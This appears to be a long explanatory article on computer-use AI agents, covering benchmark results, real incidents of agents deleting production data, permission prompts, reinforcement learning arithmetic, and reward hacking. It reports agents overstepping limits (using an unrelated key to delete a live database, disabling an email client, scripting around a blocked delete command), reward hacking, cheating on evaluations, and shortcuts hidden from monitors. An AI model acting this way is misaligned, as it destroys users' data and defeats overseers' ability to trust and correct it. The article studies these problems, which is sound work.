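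The owner of the small firm usually needs tasks fully completed, since an order with the wrong quantity may be worse than no order. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take over 163 minutes. They could generally operate the programs, but they failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, or guessed when they should have asked the user. Less than 7% of their activity went to noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

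### Accidental damage

Some of the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also did harm while working on their tasks. One published a program together with a secret key stored in the same project. Another saw that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. Across 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Much of this may be harmless, since reading a page's underlying data can simply be quicker, but an agent that bypasses the interface also misses any warnings built into it.

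Accidental damage usually involves an ambiguous instruction, a wrong belief about what an action will affect, or both, followed by a command that can't be undone. Anthropic keeps a log of such events among its own engineers. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on the laptop. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, though it could have been a colleague's.

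A wrong belief caused most of the damage at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk rented from the hosting company Railway.

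The agent needed a key for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that its holder could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request containing the key and the identifier of the volume that held the live customer data. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds. The most recent backup that Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

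When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and Crane's question already implied that something had gone badly wrong. The agent also listed the instructions it had broken, including a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Those instructions were only text in its input, and nothing enforced them.

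Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab lists more restricted kinds that already existed. He concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. He also explains that Railway recovered the data from separate backups it keeps for disasters. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route that the agent used did not. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that this route now has the same delay. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the key had far more authority than its purpose required and that the deletion took effect at once.

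Another case shows that a person's approval may not prevent a mistake. Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses, described it in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that keeps a list of the servers and databases it manages and can create or destroy everything on it. The list was on his old laptop, so on his new one Terraform found an empty list and began creating duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave the live system alone and show him what it would remove. Meanwhile, he copied the real list across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then suggested destroying everything on the list with a single command, which would be quicker. Grigorev agreed, not realising that the list now described his live site.

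Tom's Hardware reported that the command deleted two and a half years of records along with the automatic backups, which Amazon's cloud service removes when a customer deletes the database. Amazon had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to restore it. Grigorev blames the process that let the agent reach the live database, not Claude, which had advised him at the start to keep the two projects separate.

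### Safeguards and what they cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. At PocketOS, an access key that could change only web addresses would have made the deletion impossible, whatever the agent's reasoning. But somebody has to work out in advance what access each task needs, and the agent stops if they allow too little. People tend to create keys with full access because it saves them this work.

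An agent working in an isolated copy can make mistakes without damaging anything important. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in such a copy, which shows that the copy has to be truly separate. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new ability has to be configured, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Grigorev thinks a larger team should use separate cloud accounts for live and test systems, but he judged this too much work for one person, so he instead used separate Terraform projects and settings that protect the database from deletion.

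Backups help only if the accident can't destroy them too. Grigorev now copies his data every night to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls. This is cheap, but restoring a backup loses the work done since it was made, and a backup can't undo the leak of a secret. With Railway's 48-hour delay on deletion, nothing is lost if somebody notices the mistake in time, but data a customer really wants to erase remains for two more days.

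Blocking particular commands is weaker than any of these. Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked the usual command for deleting files. The agent wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but an agent that can run programs does have many ways to delete a file.

### Permission prompts

The remaining safeguard is to ask the user before a risky step. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every command and file change. A long task can involve hundreds of these interruptions, which remove much of the benefit of an agent that works while its user does something else.

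Asking users to approve commands also fails to make them look carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. An experiment provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment where none of their own data was at risk, and people may be more careful when it is. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

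Many users have stopped reading permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has another model approve or block each risky action. It became the default on several plans in August. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but those commands were designed to be obviously dangerous, and the results come from a company promoting its own product. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version missed 17%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of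 the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent, so ambiguous instructions such as "clean up old branches" remain a problem even with a second model.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems. They may do this better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users who reject a plan have probably read it, though some will have objected to its quality rather than its safety.

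## Reinforcement learning on completed tasks

A model with access to a computer may still need training to use it well. The smallest model that Cheng and colleagues tested needed reinforcement learning before a computer helped it with mathematics. In such training, a checker scores only the results, so nobody has to write down the right steps. This is convenient for training agents, but it also means that developers can't know beforehand what behaviour the training will produce.

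### The parts of the problem

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, describe an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that the agent acts step by step in a situation it can only partly see. For the firm owner's supplier request, the parts are as follows:

- The hidden state, s, is everything that is true of the computer and the services it can reach, such as each supplier's real price, the contents of the spreadsheet and the mail already sent.
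- An observation is the part of this that the model gets to read, such as one price page or an error message.
- An action is what the model writes. Strictly, every token is an action. Most tokens only lengthen the text, but when they complete a tool call, the harness runs it and the hidden state may change.
- The policy, p_θ, is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on everything so far. The θ stands for the weights.
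- The reward, R, is the number that the checker gives at the end. In this example it is 1 if the prices are correct and the right email has gone out, and 0 otherwise.

The model sees very little of the hidden state. In AppWorld, the simulated set of apps that Chen and colleagues used, the state can run to 30 million tokens, while a whole attempt uses at most about 32,000. A good policy therefore has to search for the information the task requires.

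If c is the user's request and x is the full text of an attempt, the aim of training is to find the weights that maximise

L(θ) = E[R(s, c, x)],

where E means the average over tasks and over the model's random choices. Anything the agent does that leaves R unchanged makes no difference to this aim, however much it matters to the owner.

### One training cycle

1. The training software picks a task and sets up a fresh copy of the starting state, so that every attempt begins with the same spreadsheet and no sent mail.
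2. The model makes several attempts, say eight. The software draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the attempts differ. In one, the agent opens a supplier's trade price list, and in another it uses the retail prices.
3. Each attempt ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps.
4. The checker examines the result and gives each attempt a reward.
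5. The software compares each reward with the others and calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt went than usual.
6. An optimiser changes the weights slightly. Tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. It ignores text that came from websites and tools, because the model didn't write it.
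7. The cycle begins again with the changed model.

In this cycle, the reward is used only in the calculation in step 5, and the model never reads it. The procedure alone therefore doesn't establish that a trained model "wants reward".

### The policy gradient, with numbers

Step 6 follows a formula called the policy gradient:

∇L(θ) = E[A(x) · ∇ log p_θ(x)]

The gradient ∇ log p_θ(x) is the direction of weight change that makes attempt x more likely. The advantage, A(x), scales the change, and a negative value reverses its direction. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token the model wrote, and the same A(x) multiplies every term.

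Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the mean from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The leave-one-out method instead compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven.

| | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
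|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 | 0 − 2/7 = −0.29 |

Both methods weight each success three times as heavily as each failure, so the update makes the two successful attempts considerably more likely and each of the six failures slightly less likely.

The effect is easiest to see if the whole task comes down to one decision. Suppose the agent succeeds if it opens the trade price list and fails if it doesn't, and that a single weight controls the probability of opening it, p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At the start, p is 25%, so θ is −1.10. The term ∇ log p_θ(x) is then 1 − p = 0.75 for attempts that open the list and −p = −0.25 for attempts that don't. With the GRPO values, the average over the eight attempts is

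(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43.

If the optimiser adds this to θ, p rises from 25% to 34%. With the leave-one-out values, the average is 0.21, and p rises to 29%. Real training changes billions of weights in much smaller steps.

A developer can get the same effect as GRPO's larger numbers by taking larger steps, so the more important difference between the two methods is how they weight tasks. With four successes in eight attempts, a success gets +1.00 under GRPO and +0.57 under leave-one-out, so GRPO's value is 1.75 times as large. With one success in eight, it is 2.65 times as large. GRPO thus gives relatively more weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt ends the same way.

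If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discards such groups of attempts. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to three times as many attempts to get different results. Neither remedy helps with a task the model never completes, so reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model already completes sometimes.

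### Imitation, approval and checked outcomes

Developers usually bring a model to that level by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. This training makes the model more likely to take the actions in recorded attempts by people or a stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that imitation works for short tasks but often works poorly on long ones, because errors compound. After one wrong click, the agent may be on a page that no demonstration covered. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete 36% of 50-step tasks.

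Reinforcement learning from human approval, which OpenAI used for WebGPT, rewards an attempt according to a prediction of what people would prefer. This works well for judging style and helpfulness, but a rater who sees only the agent's final message may reward it for saying it sent an email when it didn't.

When outcomes are checked, a program examines the result itself. AppWorld's tests check that the requested changes happened, that nothing else changed and that any answer is correct, so the agent gains nothing from a convincing closing message. But such reliable checks are rare for ordinary desktop work, and most websites don't let outsiders inspect their records. Yang and colleagues trained their OpenWebRL agents on live websites, so they had another model, GPT-4.1, read the record of each attempt and decide whether it had succeeded. This brings back part of the weakness of human approval,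 because the judge can only use the evidence it is given. With a weaker judge, the reward went up while real success went down, which is a case of reward hacking.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can overlap. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent only on its own successful attempts. This is equivalent to setting the advantage in the policy-gradient formula to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the agent in effect imitates its own successes. Its success rate on websites not used in training rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Part of the gain came from a prompt that made the agent keep notes and from a filter that removed repeated, useless actions. The team expected that also learning from failures would help further, but left it out because training was more stable without it.

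### Which step earned the reward

The owner's request may take forty steps, but the checker gives only one score at the end. OpenWebRL applies the same advantage to every turn of an attempt, and *Qwen-CUA* spreads a single final reward over all stages without scoring individual steps. If an agent finds the best price and then mistypes the email address, the attempt fails, and the update makes both the good search and the typing error less likely.

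Comparing many attempts corrects part of this. In the worked example, the leave-one-out values are 6/7 for a success and −2/7 for a failure. Suppose the agent opened the trade price list in both successes and in three of the six failures. The total for that step is 2 × 6/7 − 3 × 2/7, or +0.86, so the update makes the step more likely. A step with no effect should turn up about equally often in successes and failures, and if it occurs in one success and three failures, its total is zero. But if the agent happened by chance to sort the spreadsheet by name in both successes and only one failure, that useless step totals +1.43, more than the step that mattered. More attempts will usually expose such coincidences, but a long task has more steps to tell apart, and each attempt takes longer.

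A reward at the end also can't distinguish an efficient success from a wasteful one. A tutorial by Liquid AI, a company that makes small language models, shows four attempts at a browser task. The first three succeed, in one, two and three steps, and the fourth fails. If every success earns 1, GRPO gives all three successes the same advantage of +0.58.

One remedy is partial credit. Wang and colleagues give a complete success a reward of 1 and an incomplete attempt up to 0.1, depending on how many checklist items it satisfies. An attempt that satisfies three of four items earns 0.075, so the training can rank failures while giving them little reward. When the team removed partial credit, the agent's average score on eight tests fell from 53.4 to 51.2, though not every score fell. Removing the initial imitation stage did more harm, reducing the average to 48.1. Starting with a lower step limit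 also helps. The main OpenWebRL agent trained with a limit of 15 steps and later 30, and it did better on all three of the team's tests than a version that had a limit of 30 from the beginning.

### LOOP

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning without demonstrations to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in AppWorld. AppWorld simulates nine consumer apps for uses such as email, payments and shopping, and the model writes short pieces of Python that call the apps' 457 functions. The training covered only 24 scenarios, each in three variants, with six attempts per task. The reward for each attempt was the share of the task's tests it passed.

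LOOP uses the leave-one-out advantage. Because attempts are slow to collect, it also trains on each one more than once. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the version that produced the attempts, so LOOP compares the probability the current model gives each token with the probability it had when the token was written. If an update has already moved a token's probability far enough in the intended direction, LOOP stops pushing it further.

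The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The harder test includes apps that did not appear in training.

| Model or training method | Normal test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Imitating AppWorld's reference solutions | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Imitating its own successes, one round | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Imitating its own successes, many rounds | 58.3 | 32.8 |
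| LOOP with GRPO's division | 61.9 | 39.8 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |
| OpenAI o1, not trained in AppWorld | 61.9 | 36.7 |

The paper reports that every training method improved considerably on the original model except imitating the reference solutions, which nearly destroyed its ability to do the tasks. This is probably because the solutions came from people who already knew how the apps worked, so the solutions contained little of the searching that the agent needed to learn. The nine-point loss from GRPO's division is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from tasks it sometimes solves than from tasks it nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

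LOOP also made the agent more consistent. The share of scenarios in which it completed all three variants rose from 18.6% to 53.6% on the normal test. The comparison with o1 is less impressive than it looks, because o1 had no practice in AppWorld. The scores are averages over five evaluations of one trained model, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but doesn't account for variation between training runs. The agent still failed almost three tasks in ten, which the team considers too many for it to work without close supervision.

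Its behaviour changed in ways that help explain the scores:

| Behaviour on validation tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a function's documentation, per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Errors when running code, per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Giving up after a failed call (frequency) | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Submitting several pieces of code at once, per turn | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Writing "assume" or a related word, per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
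| Writing "dummy", per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |

The last row counts made-up values. Before training, the agent often tried a placeholder password, and afterwards it usually looked up the real one. In one task, the user wanted to remind his roommates about unpaid requests. The untrained agent guessed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained agent found them in the phone's contacts. The word counts are weak evidence by themselves, since a model can make an assumption without writing "assume". The documentation lookups and the fall in errors are more convincing because they measure what the agent did.

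The trained agent varied its approach rather than memorising one routine. In 100 attempts at one task, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes each used a unique sequence of calls. They followed four broad strategies, such as starting from the contacts or from the payment app's list of recent transactions. Chen and colleagues think this variety also explains why the agent could handle unfamiliar tasks after training on only 72.

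### How much it adds to newer agents

An agent's final score usually combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects most clearly, using a 27-billion-parameter model trained to operate a desktop with both mouse clicks and code. Before this training, the model completed 46.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of short desktop tasks. It completed 48.2% with reinforcement learning alone, 62.8% with imitation alone (of Claude Sonnet 4.6), and 66.4% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The 42.9% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to the model's starting score, and most of it came from imitation.

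The standard training formula lowered the agent's success rate from 62.8% to 60.5%. A script contains far more tokens than a mouse click, so scripts dominated the calculation, and the agent's use of code rose from 28% to 40% of its actions. The success rate rose to 66.4% only when the team gave every action equal weight, whatever its length. The agent then did much better with image-editing and programming software, but no better with office documents or tasks that involved several applications.

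OpenWebRL reports a larger effect on live websites. Its 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 39.3% on three tests at the start, 52.0% after imitating 412 recorded attempts and 68.4% after reinforcement learning, during which it made about 54,000 attempts. The average length of an attempt on one of the tests also fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The share of steps in which the agent wrote a diagnosis of an obstacle rose from 14% to 24%.

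| Agent | Training before reinforcement learning | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AppWorld normal test | General training only | 39.2 | 71.3 | 32.1 |
| Bai and colleagues, unseen websites | General training only | 26.2 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
| *OpenWebRL*, three live-web tests | 412 recorded attempts | 52.0 | 68.4 | 16.4 |
| *OS-Helix*, OSWorld-Verified | General training only | 46.5 | 48.2 | 1.7 |
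| *OS-Helix*, OSWorld-Verified | About 31,000 desktop samples, plus general ones | 62.8 | 66.4 | 3.7 |

Other recent results are closer to the bottom of the table. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points on OSWorld-Verified for models of three sizes that had already had extensive imitation training. In *RMSWeb* (2026), reinforcement learning raised scores on three web tests by 1.2 to 7.7 points over imitation alone.

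Thorough imitation may leave less for reinforcement learning to improve and make a model harder to change. An OpenWebRL agent that began with about 1,900 demonstrations finished with a lower score than one that began with 412, although the larger set was also less carefully selected. The amount of imitation can't fully explain how much reinforcement learning helps, because without imitation OS-Helix gained almost nothing from it, while LOOP gained a great deal. The agents, tests and rewards all differed. A likely reason is that LOOP's model could already write code that called the apps, whereas the OS-Helix model had rarely combined clicks with code, so there was little good behaviour for the training to strengthen.

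### What "goal pursuit" means

People often say that reinforcement learning makes a model pursue goals. This can mean three things:

- *Adaptive behaviour*: the system reaches an outcome from different starting points and changes what it does when something gets in the way.
- *A represented goal*: something inside the system stands for the outcome and guides its actions, so that changing this one thing changes what the system works towards.
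- *A lasting goal of its own*: the system works towards the same outcome from one task to the next, whether or not anybody has asked for it, and even against its instructions.

A thermostat has a little adaptive behaviour. It turns on the heating when a draught cools the room, but if the boiler fails, it tries nothing else. It also has a represented goal, the setting of its dial, which shows that a represented goal requires no intelligence. If somebody turns the dial from 20 to 15 degrees, the same mechanism works towards 15. The setting may stay the same for years, but it isn't the thermostat's own goal, because the thermostat does nothing to stop people from changing it.

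A conventional chess program is far more adaptive, since it finds replies to moves that its programmers never considered. Its goal is represented in its rules for scoring positions, and if a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would look for ways to lose. But it has no lasting goal of its own. It may sacrifice a queen to win, yet it does nothing to stop a losing opponent from closing the program, because it chooses only among moves on the board. A chess network that learned by reinforcement and plays without searching ahead is a harder case, because it may play just as purposefully, but nobody can point to the line of code that contains its goal.

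The supplier agent resembles that network. The evidence for adaptive behaviour is good. LOOP's agent gave up less often after errors and reached the same result in many ways, and the OpenWebRL agent identified more obstacles while taking fewer steps. If a supplier's website is down, an agent with such training will probably try a telephone directory or another supplier. Reinforcement learning strengthened an ability the models already had to some degree, since they completed some tasks before it.

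The agent has a represented goal in at least one sense, because the owner's request is part of the text it reads. If the owner writes "email the most expensive" instead of "email the cheapest", a competent agent will work towards a different result. Training may also have produced an internal representation of the outcome that steers each step, or it may have strengthened habits, such as reading the documentation and trying again after an error, that together tend to finish tasks. LOOP's table of changes looks like a list of habits, but either explanation would account for the agent's success with new apps. To decide between them, researchers would need to find a state inside the network that seems to represent the outcome, alter it and see whether the agent's actions change to match.

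These training studies don't test whether agents develop lasting goals, and their setup doesn't directly reward such goals, because each attempt starts afresh and the reward depends on a single request. An agent that kept emailing suppliers after the job was done would earn no extra reward. But the weights carry over from task to task, so training can create lasting tendencies. Cheng and colleagues report that their small model gave better answers without a computer after training with one, which they attribute to learned habits of breaking problems down and checking results. Such habits help with whatever the model is asked to do next. A tendency to finish tasks is more worrying. Finishing earns reward in every task, so training might make an agent pursue completion for its own sake.

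Suppose the owner writes, halfway through, "Stop, we no longer need the boxes." An agent that is merely adaptive can treat this as a new instruction and stop. If it sends the order anyway, it may have a goal of finishing or only a strong habit of carrying on. One such incident wouldn't show which, and the supplier would receive the order either way. Adaptive behaviour combined with a wrong belief is also enough to explain the deletion at PocketOS, without a lasting goal.

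## What the training rewards besides the user's goal

Reinforcement learning teaches an agent whatever raised its reward, and the reward only stands in for what users want. In the firm owner's supplier request, three things are easy to confuse:

- The *reward* is the checker's score in training, which depends on what the checker looked at. Once the agent is working for the firm, there is usually no checker and no reward, only the tendencies that training left behind.
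- The *request* is what the owner typed: find three suppliers, put their prices in the spreadsheet and email the cheapest.
- The *wider wishes* are what the owner would add if somebody asked. The prices should be real, the payroll file should stay closed, nobody should lie to the suppliers, and the agent should say so if it can't do the job.

Suppose the checker looked only for three numbers in the price column and an email to the supplier with the lowest one.

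| What the agent does | Reward | Request | Wider wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up three current prices and emails the cheapest supplier | 1 | Met | Met |
| Copies last year's prices and emails whoever was cheapest then | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| Poses as a much larger customer to get better prices, then emails the cheapest | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Finds only two real suppliers and tells the owner | 0 | Not met | Met |

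A better checker would fix some of this. For instance, AppWorld also checks that nothing else has changed, which brings one of the user's wider wishes into the reward. But somebody has to think of each wish beforehand, and the checker has to be able to detect when the agent ignores it. A checker that checks only the spreadsheet would miss a lie the agent told to a supplier.

A user's request can also conflict with the user's wider wishes when no checker is involved. *Agents of Chaos* describes tests of agents in realistic settings, including one in which an agent was trying to keep information in an email account confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely, and it didn't properly check that the sensitive information was gone. The owner of such an account presumably wants the information kept secret and the email working.

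### Reward hacking, wrong goals and mistakes

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* gives the example of deleting failed test cases. Tests check whether a program works, and training rewards the agent when no test fails. The agent can fix the program or delete the tests that fail, and a checker that only counts failures rewards both equally.

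A goal can also generalise wrongly when the checker has no faults. Suppose the cheapest supplier was the first search result in every training task. An agent that learned to pick the first result would get the same reward as one that learned to compare prices, so training would not favour either. If the first result at the firm were an advertisement for an expensive supplier, the agent that learned to pick the first result would email that supplier. Training scores can't reveal this problem, because the two goals lead to different results only in situations that training left out.

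Agents can make mistakes even when the reward and the goal are right. In AI Digest's timeline of one group of agents, the agents tried to run a psychology study with 18 experimental conditions. They needed 126 responses and got 39. They also asked participants for the last digit of their birth year so they could assign them to conditions at random, but they never wrote the step that did this, which made their planned analysis impossible. The agents gained nothing by leaving the step out and seem to have forgotten it.

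Each problem has a different remedy. Developers can address reward hacking by changing the checker, and a wrongly generalised goal by varying the training tasks. An agent that forgets a step needs to be more capable, but this may make reward hacking worse, because a more capable agent finds more ways to satisfy a bad checker.

### What a forbidden shortcut is worth

Whether training strengthens a shortcut depends on the shortcut's average reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 25% of the time. A shortcut the developer has forbidden works 60% of the time, and a monitor catches it 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

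If getting caught only forfeits the reward, the shortcut is worth 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 on average, against 0.25 for honest work, and training will make the shortcut more common. If the developer also subtracts 1 each time the monitor catches the shortcut, it is worth 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, and honest work wins. With a penalty of c, the value is

0.42 − 0.30c,

which equals 0.25 when c is about 0.57. Any larger penalty favours honest work.

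This calculation makes several assumptions. The monitor catches failed and successful shortcuts equally often, so catching is independent of success. It never accuses an honest attempt, and the penalty applies whether or not the shortcut worked. Each assumption matters:

- If the monitor inspects only successful attempts and catches 30% of those, the shortcut is worth 0.42 − 0.18c. A penalty of 1 leaves it at 0.24, barely below honest work, and the break-even penalty rises to about 0.94.
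- If the monitor catches shortcuts as before but also accuses 10% of honest attempts, and these suffer the same penalty of 1, honest work is worth 0.25 × 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.125. That is almost the same as the shortcut's 0.12.

The difficulty of the task and the visibility of the shortcut matter even more:

| Situation, with a penalty of 1 | Honest work | Shortcut | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
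| As above | 0.25 | 0.12 | Honest work |
| The task is impossible to do honestly | 0 | 0.12 | Shortcut |
| A better-hidden shortcut, caught 5% of the time | 0.25 | 0.52 | Shortcut |

A penalty that works on ordinary tasks can therefore fail on an impossible one, where the developer would need a penalty above 1.4. It may be easier to give the agent some reward for stopping and explaining the problem. With a reward of 0.2, stopping would earn more than the shortcut on the impossible task, but not more than an honest attempt on the ordinary one. But the agent would then also give up on hard tasks that it could complete 10% of the time, which the developer may want it to try.

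The last row of the table is more worrying because penalizing the shortcuts a monitor catches also gives the agent an incentive to hide them. If the agent sometimes hides a shortcut well enough to avoid the penalty, training strengthens that behavior. The monitor will then report fewer violations, and the developer may conclude that the penalty has worked.

The agent doesn't have to calculate anything for this to happen, but it does have to try the shortcut at least occasionally. If it takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including the shortcut. In the one-weight example of the policy gradient, the push towards the shortcut is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is the probability of taking it. The push is about 25 times as strong when w is 50% as when it is 1%, so a shortcut can stay rare through much of the training and then become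 common quickly.

### How often agents cheat

Some agents appear to weigh the chance of punishment. tbreak describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in September 2026, in which 100 agents with identical weights worked on mathematics and a way to cheat emerged. 9% exploited it and shared templates with the others, 5% started honestly and then switched to cheating, 24% refused and organised opposition, and 62% never noticed it and went on with the mathematics.

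Overall, 14% of the agents cheated, but most didn't notice an opportunity to cheat. Of the 38% that did, more than a third cheated (14 out of 38), which is the better estimate of what the model does when it sees a shortcut. But this estimate comes from one model in one setting, and the agents influenced one another, so they don't count as 38 independent trials.

One of the agents that switched had at first taken seriously a warning that cheating would earn "zero credit". After seeing other agents cheat successfully, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". In terms of the calculation, it had learned that the chance of getting caught was lower than the warning implied.

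According to StudioMeyer (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in July that every frontier model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that the problem isn't confined to one company. It doesn't show how often each model cheats, because a model that cheated once in a thousand attempts would count the same as one that cheated every time.

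Telling a model not to reward hack may not help much. According to Infosecurity Magazine, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that such instructions had a negligible effect. This makes sense if the training reward never depended on them, because training then did little to teach the model to follow them. Models from 2026 may respond better.

The magazine also lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely, and these correspond closely to the numbers in the calculation. One is that the intended task is hard or impossible, which lowers the value of honest work. Another is that the agents have many tools, which makes it more likely that some shortcut will succeed. The others are that only the final answer counts, so nobody checks the method, and that harm to outsiders carries no penalty for the agents. An agent on the live internet can easily meet all of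 these conditions.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A habit of deleting tests could affect more than tests, because training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined whether reward hacking causes emergent misalignment and what might prevent it. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, tracked when reward hacking began, and tested the models separately for misalignment.

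Without any preventive measure, misalignment rose clearly at about the point when a model started to reward hack. Models that never learned to hack showed no such increase, so reinforcement learning in general is unlikely to have been responsible. The comparison is less conclusive about whether hacking caused the rise, because the runs that discovered a hack may have differed from the others in some other way.

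The most successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable behaviour in that setting. The inoculated models still hacked, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. One explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns something general about breaking rules, whereas a model that has permission does not. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar elsewhere, because the game allows bluffing.

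If this explanation is right, convincing the model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour should also help. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training a model on synthetic documents written to instil that belief. By several measures, the model adopted it. It stated the belief when asked, defended it in debate and against hostile prompts, and took a more favourable view of its own hacks than the original model did. Yet this training did not prevent the misalignment. Perhaps the belief had no influence while the model was working on its tasks, as the paper's title suggests. Or perhaps inoculation prompts work instead because the model comes to associate the bad behaviour with the prompt, and behaves well when the prompt is absent.

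The second possibility should worry developers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when something in its input resembles the training. If inoculation prompting does this, a good score on tests without the prompt overstates how well the method works. A user could trigger the misbehaviour by accident, for example by telling an agent that only the result matters. Preventing the hacking avoids this uncertainty but requires a checker that the model can't fool.

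### The Trajectory Labs experiment

In October 2026, the AI safety research company Trajectory Labs tested what agents do when a task is impossible. It asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test made by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents had repeated instructions never to stop or give up, and the safeguards built into the model's service were on. According to Trajectory Labs, nobody told the agents to break into anything or pose as anyone.

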